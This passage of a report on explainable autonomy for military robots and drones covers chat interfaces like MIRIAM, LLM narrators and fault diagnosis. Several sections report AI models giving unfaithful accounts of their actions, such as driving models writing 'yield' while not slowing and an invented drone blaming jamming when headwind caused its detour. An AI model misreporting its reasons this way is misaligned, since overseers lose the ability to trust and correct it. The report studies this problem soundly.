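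Answering status questions such as "What is the progress of the survey?" only requires searching the database. To answer "why" questions, the researchers showed an expert videos of missions, asked the expert to explain the vehicles' behaviour aloud, and turned the comments into a decision tree of possible reasons. One branch covers a vehicle that spirals upwards, which may be surfacing for a satellite position fix before a survey or moving to the shallow depth at which it travels safely.

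When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM compares its tree of possible reasons with the mission's current state and history and lists the reasons that fit. It labels its confidence in each as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). At first it may give two reasons, both with medium confidence. If the operator asks again after more data has arrived, MIRIAM can answer, "Yes, the vehicle is doing a GPS fix (high confidence)." It can also answer "why not" questions, such as why the vehicle is not going to a particular target.

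This method works with any vehicle because it does not need access to the decision software. But the tree contains an expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour, so if a vehicle surfaces for a reason the expert never mentioned, MIRIAM can only give wrong reasons. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) expect the explanations to match operators' understanding, since the expert comes from the same group of users. That could make the explanations easy to follow, but it could also make a shared misconception harder to spot. Gavriilidis and colleagues later partly addressed this reliance on the expert with a surrogate model that learned its tree from recorded vehicle data, after an expert had sketched an initial one.

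MIRIAM also reports some events without being asked. It announces when a vehicle reaches or completes an objective and warns of faults and low batteries, as in "AUV1 reports battery levels below 50%". Critical warnings stay pinned to the window while the rest of the conversation scrolls. Operators can also ask it for reminders, such as to have the battery checked.

### Several short reasons beat one long one

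Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested how much an answer to "why?" should include. Their 21 participants worked on underwater vehicles or their software, and seven were assigned to each style of explanation. Participants watched three videos in which an operator questioned MIRIAM. One group saw every plausible reason in detail, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw every plausible reason in brief. For example, the detailed version was that the vehicle was fixing its position by GPS before a survey to collect better data, while the brief version was only "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix".

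People given several brief reasons rated their understanding highest, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for several detailed reasons and 5.0 for one detailed reason. Both differences were statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly, although it was lowest with a single reason. In one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second question. MIRIAM therefore seemed inconsistent to people shown only one reason, and the researchers suspect that this hurt their trust.

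An earlier study of song recommendations had found that detailed and complete explanations worked best. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think their result differed because their participants already knew a lot about underwater vehicles, so the detail was redundant. If so, a newly trained operator might want the longer version. A weakness that matters more for military use is that participants in their study rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood correctly or could use the information to make a decision.

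In informal feedback, users suggested that expressing uncertainty with phrases such as "it is likely" might lower their confidence in the system, so Chiyah Garcia and colleagues doubted that such phrases suited critical situations. The study of styles used the labels in brackets instead, but did not compare them with other wordings.

### Did the chat window improve situation awareness?

Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, tested whether MIRIAM helped operators follow a mission. They recruited 16 people who had worked on the SeeTrack system and showed them a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the map, a status table and the chat window side by side. The researchers paused the mission at set points to ask eight questions, ranging from the vehicle's status to whether its battery would last until recovery. Participants also said where they had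 found each answer.

On average, they answered 85% of the questions correctly. They used the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and the map and table for 3.9, sometimes using both for the same answer. They relied more on the chat even though they knew the map and table well from their work. People who used the chat more often also answered more questions correctly. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how much people like to think in diagrams, because those with a strong preference for diagrams used the chat less.

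Robb and colleagues conclude that chat supports situation awareness. The evidence is weak because every participant had the chat window, so there was no map-only group for comparison. Participants who learned the chat quickly may simply have been better at the whole task. Participants could apparently also look up answers while the mission was paused, in which case their scores partly measured how easy it was to find information rather than how well they were following events. The mission was simulated and the participants worked for the manufacturer, so the results may not carry over to military operators at sea.

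In the study, MIRIAM responded appropriately to 79% of all questions, and to 86% when misspelt and off-topic questions are excluded. One participant asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not explain the term it had just used. Others found the updates too frequent or too wordy, although the accelerated mission probably made this worse. The researchers later added definitions and explanations of the vehicle's behaviour.

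### What limits conversation in the field

Communication is the main limit underwater. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so vehicles communicate by sound. Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command*, tried MIRIAM with a real vehicle in a Scottish sea loch. The vehicle's acoustic modem had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second. An uncrewed boat relayed the signals over Wi-Fi to a control room on shore, where an operator asked about the mission in the chat window.

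At that speed, a 60-character sentence takes a small fraction of a second to send, while a 100-kilobyte photograph takes nearly a minute. In the Army's experiments, Commanders asked for about 21 pictures in each 20-minute dialogue, which would have kept such a link busy almost continuously. Sound also takes more than two seconds to travel 3,500 metres, so sending the vehicle a question and getting an answer takes about five seconds, even on a perfect link. MIRIAM avoids much of this delay by running on shore. It can ask the operator to clarify a question without contacting the vehicle, but its answers depend on what the vehicle has already sent.

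The trial also exposed problems that had not appeared in the simulator. In the simulator, vehicles were always available over Wi-Fi, so MIRIAM could not properly handle a vehicle that dropped in and out of contact. The real vehicle also sent messages in a slightly different format, which affected the position data. Mission plans and objectives came through correctly. The researchers describe the trial as a success, but their account covers questions about progress and status and does not report a test of the "why" answers. Operators still had to use SeeTrack to start or abort the mission because MIRIAM could only answer questions.

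Ground robots also have to deal with jamming, which favours running the dialogue software at the front line. JUDI recognises speech without a cloud connection, and the U.S. Army says that hundreds of training examples are enough to adapt it to a task, where commercial assistants may need thousands. But a small system that chooses among a few hundred stored replies is of little help when an operator asks something new. Language models can handle a much wider range of questions but need more powerful hardware. At one byte per parameter (a number the model learns in training), a model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes of memory, and one with 100 billion about 100.

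Noise makes speech recognition harder, and operators may need to stay quiet. The JUDI team used a speech model designed for noisy and echoing places but reported no results for use near gunfire or engines. Typing avoids both problems but occupies the operator's hands and eyes.

The operator's attention may be the hardest limit to overcome. JUDI's designers want to replace joystick control, which keeps soldiers looking down with their hands full, with a "heads-up, hands-free" conversation. According to FedScoop, JUDI can also describe the robot's actions through the soldier's headset, so the soldier can know where the robot is without looking at a screen. But the volunteers who struggled to drive and talk at the same time show that conversation takes attention too. A spoken warning can also interrupt a soldier who is listening for something else, whereas a pinned text message stays available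 until the soldier can look at it.

### Plain-language orders for drones

Newer systems use large language models to interpret orders. In early 2026, the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns plain language into tasks for several autonomous vehicles, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*.

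In February 2026, the American company Scout AI published a video of its Fury system directing a ground vehicle and several drones. According to the company, Fury turns a commander's objective into a plan, submits it for approval, gives each vehicle its task, adjusts the plan as things change and reports the damage at the end. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example of an order Fury accepts.

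In the demonstration, a drone carrying explosives destroyed an unarmed truck. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and that models of about 10 billion ran on the vehicles. Jacobs writes that the strike happened without real-time human intervention, while Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan in advance and was on the loop during the strike.

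In the demonstration, Fury took an order and carried it out. The plan it submits for the commander's approval sets out what the vehicles will do, but Scout AI's announcement does not describe any way to ask why Fury chose that plan, or why a drone identified one truck and not another as the target. If a commander said "find the red vehicle" on a street with two of them, Fury would at least need to ask which one, much as the Army's robot asked about doorways. With the drone and its log destroyed, any later answer would have to come from what the drone had transmitted or what the planning model had stored. Jacobs cites the company's estimate that Fury needs at least another year of development before deployment.

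*How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025), by the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a controller that runs language models near the front line and accepts typed or spoken orders. When the software detects a possible threat, it alerts the operator and suggests an action. The operator can confirm it, give the drone another task or ask for more detail first. The software can use only the functions that a vehicle already has, such as hovering or searching an area, and it cannot override built-in safeguards such as collision avoidance.

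BAE Systems says it has tested the controller in live trials with several inexpensive air and ground vehicles, and that operators "always have access to the AI's decision making". The company does not explain what operators see or give an example answer to a request for more detail. An operator deciding whether to confirm a suggested action would need to know which sensor reading raised the alarm and how reliable that sensor is, and a language model could easily write a fluent answer that includes neither.

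## Do explanations written by a language model say why the robot really acted?

A fluent explanation can be false or incomplete, and how it can go wrong depends on the language model's job in the robot. In some robots, other software chooses the action and keeps a log, and the model's only job is to turn the log into sentences when the operator asks. In others, a single model chooses the action and writes out its reasons. Many of these are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Engineers can check the first kind of explanation against the log, but they can't check a VLA model's stated reasons this way, because its movements come from a calculation involving billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

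### How a narrator comes to give a false reason

To answer why the scout robot skipped the doctor's office, where its laser scanner had detected rubble, a narrator needs four steps:

1. The robot's software writes entries to the log as events happen.
2. When the question arrives, other software picks out the entries that seem relevant, since the full log is too long to use.
3. It converts any images, sounds or scanner readings among them into text.
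4. The language model reads this text and writes a sentence.

A false reason can enter at any of these steps. If the log recorded the change of route but not the scanner reading that caused it, the model may make up a plausible cause, such as "I skipped the doctor's office to save battery." The same can happen if the software discarded the reading as routine. A recognition error, such as rubble labelled as a parked car, passes into the answer, as it does in a rule-following agent's trace. Even when the model is given the right log entry, it may add a second cause that nothing in the log supports.

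Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) measured how much the middle steps matter in *REFLECT*, an early system of this kind. It summarises a robot's failed kitchen task in three layers. The bottom layer holds the objects, their positions and the sounds at each moment, the middle layer keeps only the moments when something changed, and the top layer keeps the situation at the end of each step in the plan. The language model, GPT-4, uses the top layer to judge whether each step succeeded. If it judges that a step failed, it looks for the cause in the middle layer up to that time. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan. In one simulated task, the robot tried to put a pot on the stove at 00:44 with nothing in its gripper, and the model traced this to the robot dropping the pot on the way at 00:36.

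Human judges rated the explanations correct and informative for 88.4% of simulated failures in carrying out a plan and 84.2% of failures in the plan itself, but the simulator supplied perfect object labels. On recordings from a real robot arm steered by a person, the figures were 68.8% and 78.6%. For failures in carrying out a plan, the figure fell from 68.8% to 50% without the microphone data. It fell to 6% when Liu and colleagues replaced their scene descriptions with an ordinary image-captioning program, because captions such as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen" omitted whether the fridge was open. The real recordings covered only 30 failures, so removing the sound meant three fewer correct explanations out of 16. Still, the language model was the same throughout, and only the information it received changed.

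### More information can make the answer worse

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is safest to give the language model the whole log. They used a home-assistance robot with five software components, including a task planner, navigation and speech, and gave each component its own explainer, built to suit it. The planner's explainer is a language model, while the one for speech has a fixed message for a single known fault. If the log shows that a component failed or the plan was invalid, a selector sends the question to the relevant component's explainer. Otherwise, a language model picks an explainer based on the question.

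The researchers staged 20 situations on the real robot, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help. They combined each situation with three wordings of the task and three of the question, which gave 180 answers for each method.

| Method | Named the real cause | Included something false | Real cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer, chosen by the selector | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
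| All five explainers, with a model merging their answers | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

In one situation the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger. The selected explainer and the merged answer both gave that reason, but the merged answer also included the false claim that the robot's plan was wrong because it left out a trip to the kitchen. An operator could not tell from this answer which half to believe, and might waste time correcting a sound plan.

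The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, someone asked the robot why it had not gone to the living room. The planner had left out that trip, but the selector sent the question to the navigation explainer. That explainer replied that it did not have enough information, which is better than inventing a cause.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. Love and colleagues caused the faults themselves, and each fault was in a component that already had an explainer. A military vehicle could have two faults at once, or one that nobody foresaw, and this version of the selector picks only one explainer. Three of the researchers marked the answers, although they did not know which method had produced each one. However, the system ran on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, so a larger vehicle could plausibly carry it on board. Love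 and colleagues recommend that robots continuously log key events from sensing, movement and decision-making, because designers cannot foresee every question.

### Writing only from established facts

Another way to limit what a language model makes up is to restrict what it writes about. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, for instance that every plan has a cost and that one plan can have a lower cost than another. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, used one for a robot and a person inspecting computer drives together. They recorded 18 runs and stored how long each took, how many inspections it involved and how often the robot was unsure. They then used logical rules to derive further facts, such as which of two runs was faster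 and whether a run was typical.

Software strings these facts together into accurate but almost unreadable text, and a language model rewrites it. Across all 153 pairs of runs, the rewriting shortened the most detailed comparisons from 1,789 words to 132 on average. The researchers checked whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning by measuring how much the words of the two versions overlapped. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 out of 1.

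Word overlap cannot show that an explanation is true. "Run A was cheaper than run B" and "Run B was cheaper than run A" contain the same words, so the pair would score a perfect 1. The ontology makes a stricter check possible, since it holds every fact in a form software can search. A program could look up each claim in the model's sentence and withhold the sentence if any claim is missing from the ontology or reversed. This check would not catch the omission of an important fact, a real risk when the model cuts 93% of the text. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations. Each explanation also took 10 to 20 seconds to generate, which is too slow for an operator who must decide at once.

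This kind of check helps only if the robot's software recorded its reason for acting. Where there was no such record, one response was to build surrogate models that imitate a vessel's controller. Another is to ask the controlling model itself why it acted.

### When one model chooses the action and gives the reason

A VLA model that reasons in words works roughly like this:

1. It receives camera images, an instruction and often the vehicle's speed and recent positions.
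2. It writes its reasoning, for example: "A fallen tree blocks the lane. The next lane is clear. Change lanes."
3. It produces a path, using both the reasoning and everything it received in step 1.

The written reasoning may not cause the path, even though it comes first. In step 3 the model can still use the images and the speed directly, so it may arrive at the same path whatever it wrote. The reasoning can also be wrong about the scene, or call for one manoeuvre while the path follows another. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this last problem, a mismatch between the written plan and what the robot's movements achieve, a "faithfulness gap".

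An explanation is even less reliable when someone asks for it after the action. A model asked "Why did you turn?" can use the stored images, its earlier text and the path the robot took. None of these shows how the model got from the images to the path, so it has to come up with a reason that fits them.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish whether a robot's reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the robot chose its action. Writing out its reasoning might make a drone fly better without giving the operator the real reason it turned.

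### Testing a stated reason

The basic test is to remove the named cause and see whether the action changes, as engineers can do with a surrogate's reasons. Foutter and colleagues apply this test to the fallen tree. Without the tree, the vehicle should stay in its lane, and a VLA model's stated reason should change too.

In an invented example, a drone is flying up a river valley to photograph a bridge. It leaves the valley, crosses a ridge and reports, "Rerouting to avoid jamming in the valley." The valley contains both a jammer and a strong headwind. Engineers replay the moment in a simulator 20 times for each combination of the two hazards, because language models can respond differently to the same input.

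| Jamming | Headwind | Flights over the ridge | Usual stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 19 of 20 | "Avoiding jamming" |
| No | Yes | 18 of 20 | "Avoiding headwind" |
| Yes | No | 2 of 20 | "The valley is the shortest route" |
| No | No | 1 of 20 | "The valley is the shortest route" |

Removing the jammer changed the drone's stated reason but hardly changed its route, while removing the headwind sent it back to the valley. The headwind therefore caused the detour, and the original report, which blamed the jammer, was false even though the jammer was real. An operator who believes the report and knows that friendly forces have just destroyed the jammer might order the drone back into the valley, where the headwind would drain its battery.

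The engineers need to test all four combinations of the two hazards. Suppose the drone had also flown over the ridge in 19 of the 20 runs with jamming alone. Then either hazard would have been enough to send it over the ridge, and the explanation "avoiding jamming" would have been true but incomplete. Someone who only removed the jammer would have seen no change in the route and wrongly concluded that jamming played no part. Ten possible factors would give 1,024 combinations, so engineers would have to choose which ones to test. The method also needs the original inputs, so it suits testing before a mission or investigating afterwards, but is of little use to an operator mid-flight.

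Engineers can also keep the scene the same and edit the robot's written reasoning. If the reasoning produces the path, replacing "turn left" with "turn right" should change the path. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a variation that stops the reasoning after each step and makes the model act immediately. The more this action differs from the one the model would take after finishing its reasoning, the more the model depends on the remaining steps. A faster version, which ran the reasoning in parallel with the robot's movements, generally showed less dependence, probably because the reasoning lagged behind the actions. Designers of fast-reacting drones may face the same trade-off between speed and how closely actions follow the stated reasoning.

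### What the tests have found

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models for self-driving cars on about 50,000 recorded situations and tested them on 200 examples of each of 14 types of scenario. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.56 out of 100 for how closely its planned path matched good driving. A model trained to plan without reasoning scored 92.58, and one that also had no camera images scored 92.92. The score fell sharply, to 54.56, only when the researchers removed the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal. The models had learned to continue the car's current motion, which is usually a good guess over the next three seconds.

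Song and colleagues then swapped the decision in the written reasoning for an incompatible one from another scene. The score barely changed, at 92.39. They also mirrored the car's recorded movements, so that a car drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. The model reversed its planned turn but still wrote correct arguments for the original direction, and the researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected. If a drone had the same weakness, faulty position data could make it turn the wrong way while its operator read a sensible explanation of the correct turn.

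*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car, such as whether it would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Models' scores on these questions had almost no correlation with how well they planned a path (−0.1), and the model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than Song and colleagues' swaps, because a model that reasons poorly can still report its reasons accurately. In a more direct test on a single scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with text that called for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path never changed, and OpenREAD's changed only when the model was not shown the images.

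A robot's written reasoning does sometimes affect its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the written reasoning of a simulated robot arm changed what the arm did. The effect may depend on what other information the model can use. A car's speed and recent path largely predict where it will go next, but when an arm on a tabletop has several possible tasks, the model needs words to determine which one to do. If so, a drone's stated reasons would be least reliable on routine stretches of flight and more reliable when its task depends on language, but none of these studies tested a drone.

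Models that only produce text have a similar problem. Foutter and colleagues cite earlier tests in which plausible written reasoning did not reflect how a language model reached its answer, and newer studies that found the same problem in more natural settings. They also cite evidence that many measures of faithfulness are poor at identifying causes.

Better training may make a model's explanations more consistent with its actions. Foutter and colleagues, whose funders included the US Department of Defense, trained a second model to check a driving model's output for five kinds of consistency, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the justification. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. After this training, 61% of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error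 was about 4% higher.

A consistent account can still be false. The drone's report would pass all five checks, since the jammer was there, jamming is a good reason to leave a valley and the drone left it. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Their model responded properly in both words and path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, which is too few to show much of an advantage. Several models failed in ways that would alarm an operator. In a scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down, and another model wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

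### Does an overseer need to know what the system intends?

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War* (2026) that this gap undermines human oversight of AI in war. Maoz reasons that because people do not understand the inner workings of AI, having a person approve its decisions gives only an illusion of control. A person can inspect the recommendation, but not what the system was aiming at when it produced it. Maoz calls this an "intention gap" and wants more research into what happens inside AI models, including with methods from the study of human intentions. The driving results support part of this argument, because they show that a model's own account is a poor substitute for examining what happens inside it.

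A reply posted on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, accepts the need for research on models' inner workings but rejects the focus on intentions. It argues that AI models have measurable errors, and that talk of what they "intend" misdescribes them. Its example is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than a hundred children and which a preliminary military investigation attributed to outdated intelligence. AI's part in choosing the target has not been publicly established. The reply proposes a separate program that checks whether the images are out of date, with a published error rate. An officer who fires a cruise missile needs to know how it performs and how it fails, but not how its guidance algorithm works, and the reply would apply the same standard to AI.

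Even if a target-recognition program has a published error rate of 5%, the officer approving one strike does not know whether this is one of the errors, and the rate may not hold against an enemy who uses new decoys. A record of the individual case partly helps. If the screen shows the date of the satellite image, the officer can see that the image is three years old without knowing how the program weighed it. In the valley, a display showing both the jammer and the headwind would let the operator judge that the ridge was a sensible route, whichever of them had caused the detour.

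The record is less useful for predicting what the system will do next. The operator can see that the jammer has gone but can't tell whether the drone will now return to the valley, because that depends on which hazard made it leave. To find out, the operator would need a faithful explanation or a dry run of the same model with the jammer removed.

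## How does a robot find out what is wrong with itself?

As the scout's broken camera showed, a robot can give bad advice and explain it faithfully. To prevent this, the robot needs self-diagnosis, in which it detects a difference between how it is working and how it should work, identifies the part at fault, and decides what to tell the operator.

### Detecting a discrepancy

The simplest method is a built-in test, in which the robot gives one of its parts a task with a known result. At start-up it might turn its camera by ten degrees and check that the camera's position sensor registers ten degrees. Many of these tests interrupt the robot's work, so it runs them mainly before a mission and can miss faults that develop later.

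During the mission, the robot can compute a residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

A robot can look for faults by comparing what it measures with what it predicts. The prediction may come from another sensor or from a physical model, such as one that calculates how fast the robot should move on flat ground at a given motor power. A difference, or residual, near zero is normal, and a large one suggests a fault.

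Some faults, such as the scout's broken camera, never produce one large residual. At the error rates in the café example, a working camera would report nothing at 72% of buildings, so one building without a report is only weak evidence of a fault. Ten in a row would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (0.72¹⁰), but by then the soldier has relied on a dead camera at ten buildings. A built-in test is quicker. If the soldier holds up a rifle in front of the camera three times, a working camera that misses 30% of gunmen would miss all three only 2.7% of the time, provided its misses are independent.

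### Isolating the part at fault

Suppose the scout is driving to the next building. Its wheel sensors, which measure how fast the wheels turn, give a speed of 2.0 metres per second, while satellite positioning gives 0.6. The two always differ slightly, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the difference) of 0.15. The residual is 1.4, more than nine times that, so something is wrong, but with only two sources the robot can't tell which one is at fault.

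A third source settles it. A camera that tracks the ground passing beneath the robot gives 0.7 metres per second. The robot can now compare three pairs of readings, and each possible culprit leaves its own pattern:

| Wrong reading | Wheels and satellite | Wheels and camera | Satellite and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Satellite | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
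| Camera | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The wheel speed differs from the satellite speed by 1.4 and from the camera speed by 1.3, while the satellite and camera speeds differ by only 0.1. The wheel speed is therefore wrong, and the robot can navigate with the other two. If all three pairs had disagreed, at least two sources would have been wrong, and the robot would have needed a fourth source.

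### The cost of alarms

The robot also needs a threshold above which a residual counts as a fault. A common choice is three standard deviations, or "three sigma", which is 0.45 metres per second here. If normal errors follow a bell curve, working sensors exceed this threshold only 0.27% of the time. But a robot that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour:

36,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 97 false alarms an hour

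If the sensors fail once in 100 hours, the operator receives about 9,700 false alarms for every true one and would be right to ignore them all. A robot that monitored 50 residuals this way would raise more than one false alarm a second.

The usual remedy is to wait for several exceedances in a row. With three:

36,000 × 0.0027³ ≈ 0.0007 false alarms an hour

Requiring three exceedances in a row gives one false alarm in about 1,400 hours, but it delays detection. A large fault, such as the one in the wheel reading, takes only 0.2 seconds longer to confirm. A fault that shifts the residual by exactly three sigma crosses the threshold on about half the checks, so the robot needs 14 checks on average, or 1.4 seconds, to see three exceedances in a row, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single one. A single-reading alarm with the threshold raised to about 5.6 sigma would have the same false alarm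 rate but take more than 20 seconds, on average, to catch that fault.

The figure of 0.0007 holds only if each error is independent of the last. On rough ground, a wheel that leaves the surface for half a second spoils five readings in a row and sets off the alarm even though nothing is broken. The false alarm rate then depends on how often the wheels bounce, which engineers have to measure by driving the robot over rocks.

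### Searching for the fewest faults

Comparing pairs of readings works for three sensors, but a vehicle has hundreds of connected parts. Model-based diagnosis uses a description of how the parts connect and how each behaves when it works or fails. Software then searches for the smallest set of faulty parts that explains the readings. This makes sense because faults are rare. If each part fails on one mission in 1,000, a given part is 1,000 times more likely to fail than a given pair is to fail together. However, the smallest set is not always the most likely. Two parts that each fail on one mission in 20 will fail together on one in 400, 25 times as often as a part that fails on one in 10,000. Better software therefore takes failure rates into account.

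NASA put such software in charge of a spacecraft in May 1999. Remote Agent ran the experimental probe Deep Space 1, millions of miles from Earth, for 29 hours and then for another six. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three parts: a planner, a program that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. When Remote Agent ordered the camera off, for example, Livingstone worked like this:

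1. It observed the command and predicted what the sensors should show, such as no current flowing to the camera.
2. It received the actual readings, which other software had simplified into categories such as "high" or "low".
3. If the readings did not match, it searched for the likeliest combination of working and failed parts that would produce them. A stuck switch would explain both a switch sensor that read "on" and a current that kept flowing, whereas blaming the sensors would require two faults.
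4. It recommended the cheapest repair, such as sending the command again.

The model gave each of 12 switches seven possible conditions, including "stuck on" and "stuck off". That makes nearly 14 billion combinations for the switches alone, so Livingstone had to search selectively. When the readings contradicted a pair of assumptions, such as that a switch and its sensor were both working, it discarded every combination that contained the pair. Each failure-prone part also had an "unknown" condition compatible with any behaviour, so Livingstone could diagnose a failure that nobody had foreseen.

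### What Remote Agent did in flight

Engineers could not count on a real fault occurring during the test, so they simulated four faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. The responses below come from Bernard and colleagues and from JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the NASA laboratory that operated the probe.

| Simulated fault | What Remote Agent did |
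|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | Retried the switch, then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reset the unit |
| Faulty sensor | Blamed the sensor and not the device it measured |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | Changed to a control mode that used other thrusters |

In the last case, the error in the spacecraft's orientation showed only that one of two valves had stuck. Livingstone did not have to identify which, since the same change of thrusters would compensate for either. Bernard and colleagues modelled faults only in as much detail as the remedies required. That is enough to keep a vehicle going, but a mechanic replacing the valve would want to know which one had stuck.

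Remote Agent handled all four faults correctly, but the engineers had chosen faults already in its model and supplied readings that matched them. Two unplanned problems were more revealing than these simulated faults, which could not show whether real faults would produce readings that matched the model so closely.

On 18 May, Remote Agent failed to shut down the engine on schedule. Two processes in its own software were each waiting for the other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Livingstone's model covered switches, valves and sensors but not the software, so it could not diagnose the fault. In JPL's account, a member of the team credits Remote Agent with "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". Bernard and colleagues describe engineers querying the software for more information and then stopping the experiment. People seem to have made the diagnosis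 using evidence that Remote Agent supplied.

On 21 May, an engine reading was lost before it reached Remote Agent, making its estimate of the engine's state wrong. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the error was harmless. The designers had known that lost messages could cause such errors. Resending every reading at intervals would have prevented this one, but they considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

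### Deciding what to tell the operator

Remote Agent's operators followed its diagnoses on a diagram of the spacecraft. Working parts appeared in green or blue, recoverable failures in yellow, degraded parts in purple and permanent failures in red. When a part failed, an alert box popped up, and clicking on it opened the diagram at the right place. All of Remote Agent's reports took only about 10 bits per second, because the spacecraft sent a few key facts and a second copy of Livingstone on the ground worked out the rest of the spacecraft's condition from them. That is less than a thousandth of what MIRIAM's underwater modem could carry, so such reports might get through even a badly jammed radio link.

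The displays could also mislead operators. One display tracked the plan's progress but could not handle missing messages, and it showed some wrong conclusions during the flight. Another numbered the messages in order and marked any gap in the numbering on the screen, so operators knew when not to trust what they saw.

A colour shows how serious a fault is, but an operator with a robot in a street also needs to know how the fault affects the task. The scout could report what is wrong, what it is doing about it and whether it can continue: "My wheel speed is wrong. I am using satellite positioning and the camera instead, and can continue."

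When two causes remain possible, the message should mention both if the operator would respond to them differently. For example, the wheel sensor may be broken, or it may be measuring correctly while the wheels spin in mud. The robot can check by stopping its motors. If the sensor still reads 2 metres per second, it is broken. If the reading drops to zero, mud is the more likely cause. Marfil and colleagues review another way to tell such causes apart, in which a robot recreates the scene in a simulator and varies it until it can account for the odd perception.

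### When nothing is broken

If the scout has a broken wheel sensor, the operator can let it carry on and have it repaired later. If the problem is mud, the robot is working properly but cannot do the task, so the operator has to choose another route or vehicle. The operator therefore needs a competence self-assessment, the system's estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a given task.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded work on this question through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. DARPA (2019) announced the programme, saying that autonomous systems could not tell people when a change in weather or lighting made them less capable. According to *CAML*, DARPA's summary of the completed programme, operators were meant to use such information to choose machines for a mission and decide how much autonomy to give them.

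*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes work by a CAML team at BAE Systems' American company. The team used a neural network to estimate a simulated car's distance from obstacles. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second system learned how these conditions affected the network and predicted its performance. It could warn, for example, that darkness might make the network misjudge the distance to an embankment.

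This second system scored above 95% for identifying the conditions that mattered. It also correctly predicted the network's "strategy", meaning its pattern of internal activity, 90% of the time. It scored 99% for predicting the range of the network's performance when it could use all the detail it had learned, but 80% when limited to a summary of a few combinations of conditions, which is the version an operator could take in. All the images came from one simulator, so the scores are weak evidence of how the system would handle conditions that the simulator's designers left out.

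Robots that plan with explicit probabilities can estimate their chances by simulation. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call the result "machine self-confidence" and divide it into five factors:

- **Expected outcome:** how likely the results are to meet the operator's standard.
- **Solver quality:** how good a plan the software can find for this task.
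- **Model quality:** how well the robot's model and data fit the real situation.
- **Alignment:** how well the robot's goals match what the operator wants.
- **Past experience:** how the robot has done on similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for only the first two and describe fundamental difficulties with the others. This gap is serious because a robot with a wrong model, such as the café robot that had no information about the gunmen, would give itself a high chance of success.

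Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested the expected-outcome factor with 155 people online. Participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could steer it themselves or let it drive, and the task ended if it fell into a crater. Before some tasks, the robot simulated the route 100 times, weighed the good outcomes against the bad ones and reported the result on a five-step scale, as in "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

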